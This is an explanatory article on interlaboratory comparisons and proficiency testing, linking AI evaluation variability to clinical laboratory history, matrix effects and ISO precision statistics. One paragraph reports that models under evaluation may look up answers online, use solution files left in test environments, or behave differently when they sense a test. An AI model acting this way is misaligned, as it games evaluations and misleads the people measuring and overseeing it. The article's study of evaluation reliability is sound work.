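# Interlaboratory comparisons and proficiency testing for AI evaluations

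## What it means for laboratories to agree

In autumn 2024, three government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same AI model the same test of school mathematics problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points.

Hospitals, chemical laboratories and the national institutes that keep standards of mass and length ran into disagreements of this sort long before anyone tested AI models. Their remedy was the interlaboratory comparison, in which one organiser gives the same item to many laboratories and compares the results. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the final draft of the international standard for organisers of proficiency tests, defines it as two or more laboratories measuring or testing the same or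 similar items under conditions fixed beforehand. A note to the definition says that "laboratory" covers any organisation that provides information about items from experimental observation, so the term includes a government office that puts questions to a model and reports a score.

*Interlaboratory comparison*, an entry in the terminology of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), describes the usual routine. A coordinator plans the exercise, obtains and checks the items, and sends them out with instructions. The participants measure them and report their results. The coordinator evaluates the results and tells the participants how they did. Somebody then acts on the outcome. In some places the law can require the organiser to tell a regulator about a laboratory that missed an infection.

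### What a comparison can judge

The conclusions one can draw from the results depend on the purpose of the exercise. Proficiency testing is meant to judge laboratories. The organiser sets criteria in advance and scores each participant against them, usually by how far its result is from an assigned value, which stands in for the right answer. Participants work unsupervised, according to IUPAC's *proficiency testing*, so the results should roughly reflect their normal work. Some organisers in laboratory medicine call proficiency testing external quality assessment.

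A collaborative study tests a method. Every laboratory applies the same written procedure to the same items, and widely scattered results count against the procedure. (IUPAC discourages the terms "collaborative study", "round robin" and "ring test" in formal documents, but all three are still used.) Such a study is a poor test of the laboratories themselves, for reasons given in *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024), a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists. The participants replace their routine methods with a procedure that is probably new to them. The statistics may assume that every laboratory's results scatter equally. The study may also show that the procedure is not valid, in which case a laboratory learns little from its own result.

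In a key comparison, national measurement institutes test whether their standards agree, to show that those standards and the certificates they issue are equivalent across borders. ISO/IEC do not usually call key comparisons or collaborative studies "proficiency testing", because participants must establish their competence before taking part. The same is true of exercises in which laboratories jointly assign a value to a reference material, a substance that other laboratories later use to check their own work.

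The meaning of a 5-point gap between institutes depends on the type of comparison. In a proficiency test with a trustworthy assigned value, it would count against one of the institutes, and in a collaborative study, against the test procedure. In a key comparison, it would give each country a reason to hesitate before accepting another's results.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

If one person measures a steel rod about a metre long ten times in ten minutes, with the same instrument in the same room, the readings will differ slightly. Their spread is the repeatability of the measurement. If ten workshops measure the rod, each with its own instrument, staff and room, the spread of their results is the reproducibility. It is usually larger than the repeatability. ISO (1986), in its standard on the precision of test methods, expected results from different operators or different equipment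 to vary more than those of one operator with one instrument.

A measurand is the quantity that someone sets out to measure. JCGM's *measurand*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, gives the example of a steel rod's length at 20 °C. If the room is at 23 °C, the rod is longer, by roughly 0.035 mm per metre, and the workshop has to correct its reading. A workshop that forgets the correction can repeat the measurement and get nearly the same wrong length each time, with a small error bar, because the warm room affects every reading alike. A result from a cooler workshop might expose the mistake.

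Measurement specialists define "reproducibility" more or less strictly. Under IUPAC's definition, the method stays fixed while the operator, apparatus and laboratory change. The JCGM definition also allows different measuring systems to use different procedures, with a note that the changed and unchanged conditions should be listed. The looser definition is more useful for AI because two evaluators of the same model may well have written their own prompts and scoring code.

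Machine-learning authors often use "reproducibility" in a different sense, to mean getting the same result by rerunning the same code on the same data. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces this sense to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who thought a clerk could do the checking. The Center for Open Science adopted a similar definition in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability*. Belz (2022), in *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP*, compared several definitions from computing and language processing and found that no two fully agreed. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) list, among the lessons of a workshop on AI, the need for terms that both the metrology and AI communities recognise.

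Rerunning code is a check that passes or fails, whereas reproducibility in the measurement sense is the size of the spread among results. In a worked example, Belz collected results for a published program that grades essays. Its simplest version had originally scored 0.428 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four other teams produced seven further scores, six of them with the original code, ranging from 0.426 to 0.600. The standard deviation of all eight scores, corrected for the small sample, was about 15 per cent of the mean. One team kept the original code, random seeding and data split, changed the software environment, and got 0.574. Two other versions of the program had spreads below 5 per cent. Access to the code evidently did not ensure the same score, and the size of the spread had to be measured.

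### How an AI evaluation runs

An evaluation of a language model starts from items, which are questions or tasks, such as a word problem about the price of apples. The evaluator puts each item in a prompt, which adds instructions and perhaps a few worked examples or a request to reason step by step. The model then answers under settings that include temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each next word, and a limit on the answer's length. In many models, the evaluator can also adjust the amount of reasoning. Some tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, require more than a written answer. For these, the evaluator adds a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the output and lets the model continue for many steps.

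Scoring turns the model's responses into a number. For the apples question, a short program can extract the final figure and compare it with the answer key, although a program that looks for "12" will mark "twelve" wrong. Essays and plans have no such key, so evaluators commonly use a model judge, an AI model that grades them against a list of criteria. The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the results. If the model gets several attempts at each item, the evaluator can average them or count the item as solved when any attempt succeeds, which never gives a lower score than averaging.

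In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this full set of procedures the evaluation protocol. The Network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance also covers elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows what it can do. The Network advises evaluators to make these adjustments on one part of the items, as a rule of thumb 70 to 80 per cent, and to keep the rest unseen for the final score. An evaluator who tunes the prompt on the questions used for the final score is likely to overstate what the model can do.

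An evaluator who runs the finished protocol twice will probably get slightly different scores, even with the temperature set to zero so that the model always takes the most likely next word. Companies that run models process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the rounding enough to alter a close choice between two words. Scores can also vary when a model does the judging. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of repeated items at temperature zero, and two identical runs over 20 cases whose accuracy differed by 0.056. Twenty cases are very few, and a longer test should repeat better. This variation is the AI counterpart of one person measuring the rod ten times. The error bars that evaluators report typically cover it, along with the chance selection of test items, but not whatever another evaluator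 would have done differently.

### The sample, the instrument and the laboratory

Belz sorts the conditions of a measurement into object, method and procedure, and counts the people who carried it out as part of the procedure. A similar grouping lets us compare an AI evaluation with a chemical measurement, here of lead in drinking water.

| | Lead in drinking water | School mathematics test for a model |
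|---|---|---|
| Sample | A bottle of the water | The model, in a stated version |
| Measurand | Mass of lead per litre | Share of such problems that the model solves under stated conditions |
| Method | The written procedure | The evaluation protocol as written |
| Instrument | A spectrometer | The items, and the software that presents them and scores the answers, with any model judge |
| Laboratory | Staff, premises and habits | The evaluator: its staff, computers and code, and every choice that the protocol left open |

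The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement institute of the United States, also calls automated benchmark evaluations "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It acknowledges that consistent practices for them are only beginning to emerge.

The analogy with laboratory testing works best for the sample, provided that the model's weights are open. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, so there is no need for the checks a chemist makes after dividing a tank of water among fifty bottles, to confirm that the bottles are alike and stay alike in the post. But evaluators may not run the same file in the same way. Some store the numbers at lower precision to save memory, which engineers call quantisation, and faults in the software that runs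 the model can degrade it in ways that barely show in an overall score.

The evaluator of a closed model never holds the sample, because the developer keeps the weights and runs the model. The evaluator sends prompts to an online service and receives answers. The glossary in NIST (2025) describes the object of a test as a system to which NIST has "API access", a connection through which one program sends requests to another. Two evaluators cannot easily confirm that the service ran the same model on the days they tested it, or that it applied the same length limits and safeguards. Several companies may also offer the same model, and the Network warns that its capabilities can differ materially between them.

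In AI evaluation, the sample is also hard to separate from the laboratory. The amount of lead in a water sample does not depend on the chemist's diligence, but a model's score on a hard task depends partly on the evaluator's scaffold and elicitation effort. Chemistry has milder cases, such as the fibre content of a food, which depends on the procedure that defines fibre. When two evaluators using different prompts disagree, both may have measured correctly but had different measurands. The Network accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to learn what a model can do, but wants the same scoring criteria and graders in every case.

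Unlike a water sample, an AI model can respond to the test. The Network's list of common problems includes models that search for the answers online or use solution files left in the test environment, and models that may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. A difference between two evaluators' set-ups, such as whether the model had internet access, can therefore change the model's behaviour as well as how well they measure it.

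A reported score can reflect the evaluator as well as the model. If a single evaluator reports 90 per cent, a reader cannot tell from that alone whether the model solves 90 per cent of the problems or solves 95 per cent and was marked by a faulty scoring program. The procedure in Belz suggests how to estimate the evaluator's effect. Researchers repeat the measurement with every condition fixed and record the spread of results, then change the condition of interest, here the evaluator, and record the spread again. The increase in spread estimates how much changing the evaluator contributed. This requires several evaluators to test the same model and to report how much their own repeated runs differ as well as their scores.

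## Hospital laboratories and compulsory proficiency tests, 1947 to today

Just after the Second World War, clinical laboratories in Pennsylvania found out how much their results differed. F. William Sunderman, a laboratory scientist, and colleagues across the state kept finding wrong test results. In 1945 they sent one another samples of serum, the liquid part of clotted blood, and compared their answers. According to *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*, a history by WSLH Proficiency Testing, a Wisconsin organiser of such tests, the results were bad enough that a committee of the state medical society asked for a check on the common chemical tests in hospitals throughout Pennsylvania.

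Sunderman and W. P. Belk published that survey in 1947. Accounts of its size differ slightly. Eckfeldt, in *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability*, counts 59 laboratories and seven substances, including glucose and haemoglobin. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* gives about 60 laboratories and nine substances, dissolved in water. On average, about 35 per cent of the results were satisfactory, about 50 per cent were unsatisfactory and 15 per cent were gross errors. A solution in water should have been one of the easier samples to measure, because it lacks the proteins and fats that can interfere with tests on blood, so results for patients' samples were probably no better.

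The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which had Sunderman on its founding board, then proposed a national survey of 100 to 200 laboratories. By 1949 the plan had grown to 650 laboratories, and some 500 returned results. Each received solutions of glucose, urea, chloride, calcium and cholesterol at two concentrations. The results varied so much that the board delayed publishing them until it could find ways to improve the methods. CAP now admits that the board also feared people would misread the figures and use them against pathologists. In 1951 CAP began to offer standard solutions, and further surveys followed.

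All of this was voluntary. That changed after 1966, when Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, made the government a large buyer of laboratory tests. A Senate subcommittee had the Pennsylvania survey among its papers when it considered the first Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act, which Congress passed in 1967. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) replaced that act with much wider rules, and their proficiency testing requirements reached the last groups of laboratories in January 1994. CAP had opened its surveys to non-members in 1961, according to *Seventy-five years of service*, and became one of the approved organisers. By 2001 it had more than 25,000 participating laboratories. Eckfeldt, presenting CAP's own view, writes that people saw the surveys mainly as a means of education until 1988, and then as a means of regulation.

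### One round of the American scheme

MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing* points out that proficiency testing is the only outside check on performance that CLIA requires, though CLIA also regulates staff qualifications and internal quality control. Every laboratory that does more than the simplest tests on patients must enrol with an approved organiser. For most tests, the federal regulations require at least five samples per round and three rounds a year at roughly equal intervals (eCFR, *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*). In chemistry, the year's samples must cover the range of values doctors would expect in patients.

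The organiser then needs a target value, the American regulation's name for the assigned value. Under eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, it has three options when a peer group (laboratories with similar instruments, methods or reagents) has at least ten members. It can use the mean of all participants, after dropping results more than three standard deviations from the original mean. It can use a value from a reference method, meaning one whose accuracy specialists have established. If no such method is available, it can use the peer group's mean. For smaller groups, the default is the mean of all participants. The organiser must also look for at least 80 per cent agreement, either among ten or more referee laboratories or among all participants, and must try both before deciding not to grade a sample.

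For glucose, a result is acceptable if it is within 8 per cent of the target or within 6 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), whichever allows the larger error. At a target of 50 mg/dL, 8 per cent is 4 mg/dL, so the fixed limit of 6 applies. Above 75 mg/dL, the percentage limit is larger. These limits have been in force since 2025. Eckfeldt gives the earlier limit as 10 per cent. Suppose a laboratory's instrument reads 9 per cent too high on every sample, and the five targets in a round are as follows.

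| Target (mg/dL) | Laboratory's result | Error | Allowed at 10 per cent | Allowed since 2025 | Verdict since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | Acceptable |
| 90 | 98.1 | 8.1 | 9 | 7.2 | Unacceptable |
| 130 | 141.7 | 11.7 | 13 | 10.4 | Unacceptable |
| 200 | 218 | 18 | 20 | 16 | Unacceptable |
| 320 | 348.8 | 28.8 | 32 | 25.6 | Unacceptable |

The laboratory would have scored 100 per cent under the old limit but scores 20 per cent under the new one. The pass mark for each analyte is 80 per cent, or four samples out of five.

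Regulators tightened many other limits at the same time. A comparison of the current text with Code of Federal Regulations' *42 C.F.R. § 493.931* shows that the limit for potassium fell from 0.5 to 0.3 millimoles per litre and that for triglycerides from 25 to 15 per cent. ACHC's *CMS Changes to Proficiency Testing* (2024), a notice from an accreditation body, shows the limit for haemoglobin falling from the 7 per cent that two large organisers had allowed to 4 per cent. The government explained in Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) that instruments had become more accurate and precise since the first rules took effect. As instruments improve, a fixed limit may stop separating good laboratories from bad because nearly all of them pass.

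A laboratory that scores below 80 per cent must correct the problem, with training or technical help where needed, and keep a record of the correction for two years. A laboratory that doesn't take part normally scores zero. Under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories*, performance is "unsatisfactory" after one failure and "unsuccessful" after two in a row or two in three rounds. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces CLIA, can then intervene. The first time, it may order only training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory offers no satisfactory evidence of having tackled the problem, or its record is poor. Heavier sanctions include suspending the laboratory's certificate for the type of test it failed and stopping its Medicare payments. These last at least six months, and the laboratory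 must pass two consecutive rounds before CMS will consider reinstating it.

With five samples in a round, a laboratory whose results fall outside the limits 30 per cent of the time, independently from sample to sample, will still pass about 53 per cent of rounds. A laboratory with an error rate of 10 per cent will fail about 8 per cent of them. A single score is therefore rather weak evidence about a laboratory near the borderline, so the rule about repeated failures makes sense.

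### Peer groups and the right answer

Most of CAP's targets in Eckfeldt's time were peer-group means. CAP's *2003 fresh frozen human serum sample* explains that comparison with a peer group lets a laboratory check that it is using its equipment properly and getting the same results as other users. The comparison cannot reveal an error that the whole group shares. Suppose that every instrument of one make reads glucose 10 per cent too high. On a sample that contains 100 mg/dL, the peer mean will be 110, and any result from 101.2 to 118.8 will pass. A laboratory that corrected the fault and reported 100 would fail.

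Tietz and two colleagues made this objection in a 1992 article, which Eckfeldt quotes. They thought peer-group grading amounted to endorsing inaccurate methods and the laboratories that used them. Similarly, if AI evaluators all used the same scoring software, their agreement would not show that the software marks answers correctly.

In about 1993 CAP's chemistry committee began grading glucose against a single target for all laboratories. A marketing executive at a large instrument manufacturer thought this unfair to the company's method and urged all its American customers to leave the CAP surveys. CAP's president wrote to the company's chief executive to suggest a more constructive approach. But by about 1998 CAP's committees had moved most of the regulated tests to peer-group targets. Around 2000 the chemistry committee tried a compromise, giving each laboratory a peer-group grade for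 the regulators and a second grade, based on reference methods, for its own education. Some regulators began to penalise laboratories for poor educational grades, and most committees dropped those grades in early 2002.

This episode suggests that laboratories will accept a harsher standard more readily when nobody can punish them for missing it. European organisers have always preferred schemes that emphasise education, according to *Control interno de la calidad y garantía externa de la calidad*, a Spanish review. It adds that when a laboratory takes part in both an educational scheme and a compulsory one, its results for the same analyte can be acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other.

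### Samples that do not behave like blood

CAP's committees also had a technical reason for avoiding a single target. An organiser needs a large batch of identical samples that will stay stable in the post, so it pools serum or plasma, often adds more of the analyte, and may freeze-dry the product. This processing can change the sample's matrix, which is everything in it apart from the analyte, and the change affects results on some instruments but not others. Chemists call a processed sample commutable if the results from different methods are related in the same way as they are for patients' samples. When a sample is not commutable, two laboratories that agree on every patient can disagree on the proficiency test, and the test can also fail to reveal disagreements about patients.

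Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, describes an experiment in New York State, where he worked for the health department. The organisers sent laboratories three kinds of sample in one round: liquid serum with little added to it, liquid serum made from plasma, and freeze-dried serum made from plasma. They made the concentrations comparable where they could, and looked at twelve analytes. For HDL cholesterol, the standard deviation between laboratories was 11.4 per cent of the mean on the serum with little added, 28.7 per cent on the liquid serum made from plasma and 52.1 per cent on the freeze-dried serum. For creatinine, a measure of kidney function, it was 10.4 per cent on liquid samples and 44.9 per cent on freeze-dried ones. For glucose, it was 6.9 per cent on both. An organiser who had only the freeze-dried samples would have concluded that New York's laboratories measured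 creatinine badly, when most of the disagreement came from the samples.

Errors in adding water back to the powder do not seem to explain the result, since they would have affected glucose as well. For the enzyme creatine kinase, the laboratories' results on the liquid sample formed a single group around 149 units per litre. On the freeze-dried sample, the same methods produced results that appeared to form two separate groups, as would be expected if the processing had affected some methods but not others.

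CAP ran a larger study in 1994. It sent frozen fresh serum to 700 laboratories that used one of 14 methods, along with its regular survey samples, and had them measure eleven analytes in triplicate. For each method the researchers could then split the error into two parts. The error on fresh serum was the calibration bias, which would affect patients. The error on the survey sample contained the calibration bias and the effect of the altered matrix, so subtracting one from the other gave the matrix bias:

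matrix bias = survey bias − calibration bias

A method might read fresh serum correctly but read a survey sample 5 per cent low. Its calibration bias would be zero and its matrix bias −5 per cent. A laboratory using this method would look inaccurate when graded against a reference value. If it raised its calibration by 5 per cent in response, it would do better on the next test but report patient values 5 per cent too high. Eckfeldt reports that such adjustments did make patients' results less accurate.

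Sending fresh frozen serum every time is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. The 1994 study cost about $150,000 and made CAP's board very hesitant to approve another. Its findings applied only to that year's survey material, which CAP replaced in 1998. CAP did include a sample prepared to resemble fresh serum in a 2003 survey. Matrix effects do not fully justify peer groups, though. Rej thought peer groups should be used only for samples that show a matrix effect, and complained that organisers' criteria for forming the groups were vague.

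### Whether testing made laboratories better

Laboratories have become far more accurate since 1947. Eckfeldt, comparing the Pennsylvania results for glucose and haemoglobin with CAP surveys from 1999 and 2000, calls the improvement huge. How much of it came from proficiency testing is much less clear, and the effect of making testing compulsory is even harder to isolate. Laboratories also moved from manual methods to automated instruments over the same period. Evenson (1988), in *Inaccuracies in Clinical Chemical Analysis*, names certified reference materials, definitive methods and better ways of detecting interference as significant reasons for the progress of the previous 25 years. Most of that progress came before CLIA.

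The early evidence was poor. In 1971 the federal health department commissioned the National Bureau of Standards to survey clinical laboratories nationwide, partly because existing studies differed so much in timing, sample size and choice of analytes that nobody could sensibly combine them. The bureau's analysts compared licensed and volunteer laboratories over two years and could not detect any meaningful change in how far either group was, on average, from the reference laboratories' values.

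New York offers something closer to an experiment. The state added two pituitary hormones, LH and FSH, to its compulsory scheme and tested laboratories twice within four months. Rej gives these results:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, LH | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| Laboratories failing, LH | 19 | 6 |
| Average score, FSH | 85.3% | 96.6% |
| Laboratories failing, FSH | 10 | 1 |

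Four months is too short for most laboratories to have replaced their instruments, so this is better evidence than any comparison across decades. But there was no comparison group of untested laboratories. Some laboratories that failed the first time may have been unlucky and would have done better on a second attempt anyway. Others may have learned how to handle the test samples. Rej also notes that some laboratories stopped offering the tests, which would raise the average if they were mostly weak ones. Patients would still benefit from that, even if no laboratory got better.

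Later gains are difficult to detect because most laboratories score near the top. Of about 600 laboratories in New York's haematology test, 78 per cent had perfect scores and only two fell below the pass mark of 80 per cent. A five-year federal review found that the average number of major deficiencies per laboratory fell from 16 to 6 under a programme of inspection and accreditation, but Rej warns against crediting that to proficiency testing alone. Compulsory schemes also leave no comparison group, because every laboratory has to join.

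The evidence seems good enough to conclude that laboratories often correct or abandon a test when someone first checks it. There is much less evidence that further yearly rounds make laboratories more accurate, as opposed to catching the occasional one whose accuracy has declined.

### Special treatment

The New York scores, like those from any announced test, also depend on how laboratories treat the samples. A proficiency sample usually comes in a distinctive vial, skips the early steps a patient's sample goes through, and is reported on a separate form. Staff who recognise it can recalibrate the instrument first, assign their best technician, or run the sample several times and average the results. Rej cites survey evidence that special treatment was common in the mid-1980s. It could raise scores, but in his experience of two decades of inspections it could also lower them, because staff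 were departing from a routine they knew.

Current rules require the people who normally do the test to run the proficiency samples alongside patients' samples, by the usual method and the usual number of times. The person who did the testing and the laboratory's director must both attest to this. Until the reporting deadline, a laboratory may not discuss its results with any other laboratory, including other sites of the same company.

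A laboratory also may not send a proficiency testing sample to another laboratory. This can conflict with the duty to treat the sample like a patient's, because many laboratories routinely send certain specimens elsewhere for confirmation. Under the regulation, the laboratory should follow its normal procedure up to the point of referral and then stop. A first referral that would have been correct for a patient's specimen now counts as improper but not intentional. Under an older version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, a laboratory automatically lost its certificate for any intentional referral.

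Under the present rules, the penalty for sending a proficiency sample to another laboratory depends mainly on whether the sender received and reported the other laboratory's result. If it intentionally sent the sample and reported the result as its own, or if it is a repeat offender, CMS revokes its certificate and bars its owner and operator from running a certified laboratory, both for at least a year. If it received the result before the deadline but did not report it, CMS suspends or limits the certificate for less than a year. If it received no result before the deadline, CMS fines it and requires staff training. A laboratory that receives another laboratory's proficiency sample must tell CMS, whatever the reason the sample was sent.

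In August 1999, according to Department of Health and Human Services records, CMS gave a laboratory a fuller explanation of why it was imposing sanctions. It said the laboratory had either referred its proficiency samples to another laboratory or improperly collaborated with one on testing them. CMS also responded to each of the laboratory's arguments about its records, and the laboratory requested a hearing two days later. Such copying is hard to prove from scores alone because two competent laboratories should get similar results, so records of who tested which samples, and when, are important.

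Rules cannot stop a technician from taking extra care with a known proficiency sample, so some organisers have tried disguising the samples as patients'. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control used blind samples to test drug-testing laboratories in the 1980s. Blind scores are not strictly comparable with announced ones because a disguised sample also goes through the laboratory's reception and reporting systems, which can introduce errors.

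New York tried a simpler comparison with blood gases, a test on which a laboratory can improve its chances by recalibrating or replacing electrodes. It posted four sets of three vials on a known schedule, and inspectors brought a fifth set on unannounced visits. The average score was 91.6 per cent by post and 87.6 per cent in person, a small but statistically significant difference. The two scores were correlated (r² = 0.49), so one accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Advance notice may well explain the four-point difference, but the inspector's presence could also have made staff perform worse, and a single set of three vials gives a rough score.

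The state's other method avoided both special treatment and altered samples. During annual inspections, officials took portions of two serum samples that the laboratory had already tested for patients, and the state's laboratory measured them again by a reference method. More than 200 laboratories took part, for either cholesterol or theophylline, an asthma drug. For theophylline, every laboratory rated substandard in the ordinary proficiency test was also substandard on patients' samples, and 94 per cent of those that had passed the test did acceptable work on patients' samples. For cholesterol, 88 per cent of the patients' results were within 10 per cent of the reference value, against about 85 per cent in the proficiency test. Errors in the cholesterol results put the patient in too low a category of heart risk for 13 specimens (4.4 per cent) and in too high a category for 7.

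For these two analytes, the ordinary announced test was a good guide to routine work. Both are stable and have reference methods, which probably made them favourable cases. Creatinine results on the old freeze-dried samples would have been a much worse guide.

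## How chemists learned to measure disagreement, 1950s to today

W. J. Youden, an analytical chemist who joined the US National Bureau of Standards as a statistician in 1948, used an old set of results to show that a laboratory can miss errors if it checks only its own work. An analyst had measured the carbon in pure ephedrine hydrochloride, a decongestant, six times. The results ranged from 59.09 to 59.27 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.065. The correct value, calculated from the chemical formula, is 59.55. The analyst's average of 59.15 was too low by about six times the standard deviation, and more repeats would not have revealed the error. Another chemist's four results for the compound averaged 59.62.

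The National Bureau of Standards' *Precision Measurement and Calibration* (1969) reprints several of Youden's papers on this problem. He separated random error, which changes from one repeat to the next, from systematic error, or bias, which stays the same.

### Youden's two-sample plot

In 1959 Youden published a simple way to see which kind of error was causing laboratories to disagree. The organiser sends every laboratory two similar materials, A and B, and each laboratory measures each once. The organiser plots each laboratory as one point on a graph, with its result for A on the horizontal axis and for B on the vertical, then draws a vertical line at the median for A and a horizontal line at the median for B. These lines divide the graph into four quadrants.

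If laboratories made only random errors, one that was high on A would be equally likely to be high or low on B, and the points would form a roughly circular cloud. If each laboratory had its own bias, it would tend to be high on both materials or low on both, and the points would stretch along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. Youden wrote that the points had concentrated along this diagonal for every existing test procedure he had come across. Uneven samples cannot explain the pattern, because a laboratory that got a rich portion of A would be no more likely to get a rich portion of B.

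One of his examples used 29 laboratories that measured the insoluble residue in two cements. He set aside four with extreme results, three of them far out along the diagonal. For each of the other 25, he subtracted one cement's result from the other's. A bias that affects both results equally cancels out, so the differences vary only through random error. After he subtracted the average difference between the cements, the remaining differences had a mean absolute value of 0.053 percentage points. For normally distributed errors, multiplying this by 0.886 gives the standard deviation of a single result, here 0.047. If no laboratory is biased, a circle with a radius of 2.45 standard deviations, centred where the median lines cross, should contain 95 per cent of the points. Eleven of the 29 laboratories were outside it, when chance alone would have put one or two there.

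Youden called the evidence conclusive that laboratories disagreed mainly because their biases differed. He also argued that if poor repeatability were the main problem, chemists would have no use for standard samples of known composition, since they could improve repeatability by comparing their own duplicates. The cement figures are a little less clear-cut. Among the 25 laboratories he kept, the correlation between each laboratory's two results implies that biases had a standard deviation of about 0.045, roughly the same as the random error. Bias was the larger source of disagreement only when the extreme laboratories were included.

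Youden took a long, narrow cloud of points as a sign that the organiser should check the written procedure before blaming the laboratories, many of which were probably following their own versions of it with great care. The biases could also persist. When eight laboratories measured calcium oxide in two pairs of cement samples, the same laboratory gave the highest results for both pairs. The bureau, now called NIST, still uses the plot, as its *Youden PT Analysis Supplemental Report* (2023) explains. IUPAC's *Youden plot* includes one for 218 laboratories that measured creatinine in urine.

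### The ISO model

The plot shows that laboratories are biased, but an organiser usually wants to know by how much. The international standard ISO 5725, on the accuracy of measurement methods, uses this model:

result = general mean + laboratory effect + repeat error

The general mean is the average that the method would give for the material across all laboratories, which may differ from the true value. The laboratory effect is the amount by which one laboratory's long-run average differs from the general mean. The repeat error changes with every measurement. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) uses "trueness" for how close a long-run average is to the true or accepted value, and "precision" for how close results are to each other.

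The model has three standard deviations. The repeatability standard deviation, s_r, describes the repeat errors within a laboratory. The between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L, describes the laboratory effects. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, describes single results from different laboratories, which contain both. If the two kinds of error are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

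s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The basic model assumes that repeat errors are equally large in every laboratory. Youden thought this reasonable for laboratories with similar equipment and training, partly because apparent differences in precision are often due to chance. If six equally precise laboratories each make five measurements, the largest estimated standard deviation can easily be five times the smallest.

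Suppose that four laboratories each measure the copper in an animal feed three times, in milligrams per kilogram. The figures are invented.

| Laboratory | Results | Average | Variance of the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 | 10.2 | 0.01 |
| B | 9.4, 9.5, 9.6 | 9.5 | 0.01 |
| C | 10.8, 11.0, 11.2 | 11.0 | 0.04 |
| D | 9.7, 9.9, 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.04 |

The average of the four variances is 0.025, and its square root, s_r, is 0.16. The general mean is 10.15. The laboratories' averages differ from it by 0.05, −0.65, 0.85 and −0.25. The squares of these differences add up to 1.21, and dividing by three (one less than the number of laboratories) gives a variance of 0.403.

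This variance is slightly larger than s_L², because averages of three readings would differ a little by chance even if no laboratory had a bias. Chance contributes a variance of 0.025 ÷ 3, or 0.008. Subtracting it leaves s_L² = 0.395, so s_L = 0.63. Adding the variance of a single repeat, 0.025, to s_L² gives s_R² = 0.420 and s_R = 0.65, so nearly all the spread comes from differences between laboratories.

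A laboratory that knew only its own three readings would calculate a standard error of 0.16 ÷ √3, or about 0.09, for their average. Laboratory C might report 11.0 ± 0.18 and laboratory B 9.5 ± 0.18, and both would look precise. If each took 300 readings, the error bars would shrink to a tenth of their size, but the gap of 1.5 would remain. The problem affects the best laboratories too. Toman and Possolo (2009), who illustrate their method with a key comparison, note in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons* that laboratories often differ by substantially more than their stated uncertainties.

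Chemists also use these standard deviations to decide when a disagreement deserves attention. Two single results from different laboratories should differ by less than 2.8 × s_R about 95 per cent of the time. The factor 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, with the √2 included because both results vary. In the copper example, the limit is 1.8 for results from different laboratories and 0.44 for two results from the same laboratory.

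The subtraction that gives s_L² sometimes produces a negative number, because the laboratories' averages happen to be closer together than their repeat errors would suggest. William Horwitz, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, gave a rule for this case in *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies* (Horwitz, 1995). The analyst sets s_L to zero and s_R equal to s_r. When there are few laboratories, such a result is weak evidence that they have no biases.

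Under his protocol, the analyst also removes outliers. One test identifies laboratories whose repeats vary unusually widely, and another identifies those whose averages are unusually far from the rest. The analyst can remove at most two-ninths of the laboratories, should preferably trace suspect results to mistakes, and must report the number of outlying laboratories. The published s_R describes only the laboratories that remain, so a customer who sends a sample to a laboratory chosen at random should probably expect somewhat more variation.

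### How many laboratories are enough

With p laboratories, the relative uncertainty of an estimated between-laboratory standard deviation is approximately

1 ÷ √(2(p − 1))

This assumes normally distributed laboratory effects and enough repeats for the laboratory averages to be precise. With three laboratories, the number in the 2024 mathematics test, the uncertainty is about 50 per cent. With nine it is 25 per cent, and the organiser would need 51 to reach 10 per cent. Extra repeats within each laboratory hardly help, because they add no new laboratories to compare.

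With very few laboratories, the approximation understates the uncertainty. The four laboratories in the copper example gave a between-laboratory standard deviation of 0.63, with an uncertainty of about 41 per cent by the formula. But an exact 95 per cent interval for the spread of the laboratory averages runs from about 0.36 to 2.4. Four laboratories can therefore show that biases exist, but their typical size remains very uncertain.

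Horwitz's protocol requires at least eight laboratories, which corresponds to an uncertainty of about 27 per cent. If the instruments are very expensive or few laboratories can do the work, it allows fewer, with a minimum of five (35 per cent). It also requires at least five materials, or three in a special case, because a method may behave differently at different concentrations. ISO (2023) describes more elaborate designs that can reduce the number of laboratories needed.

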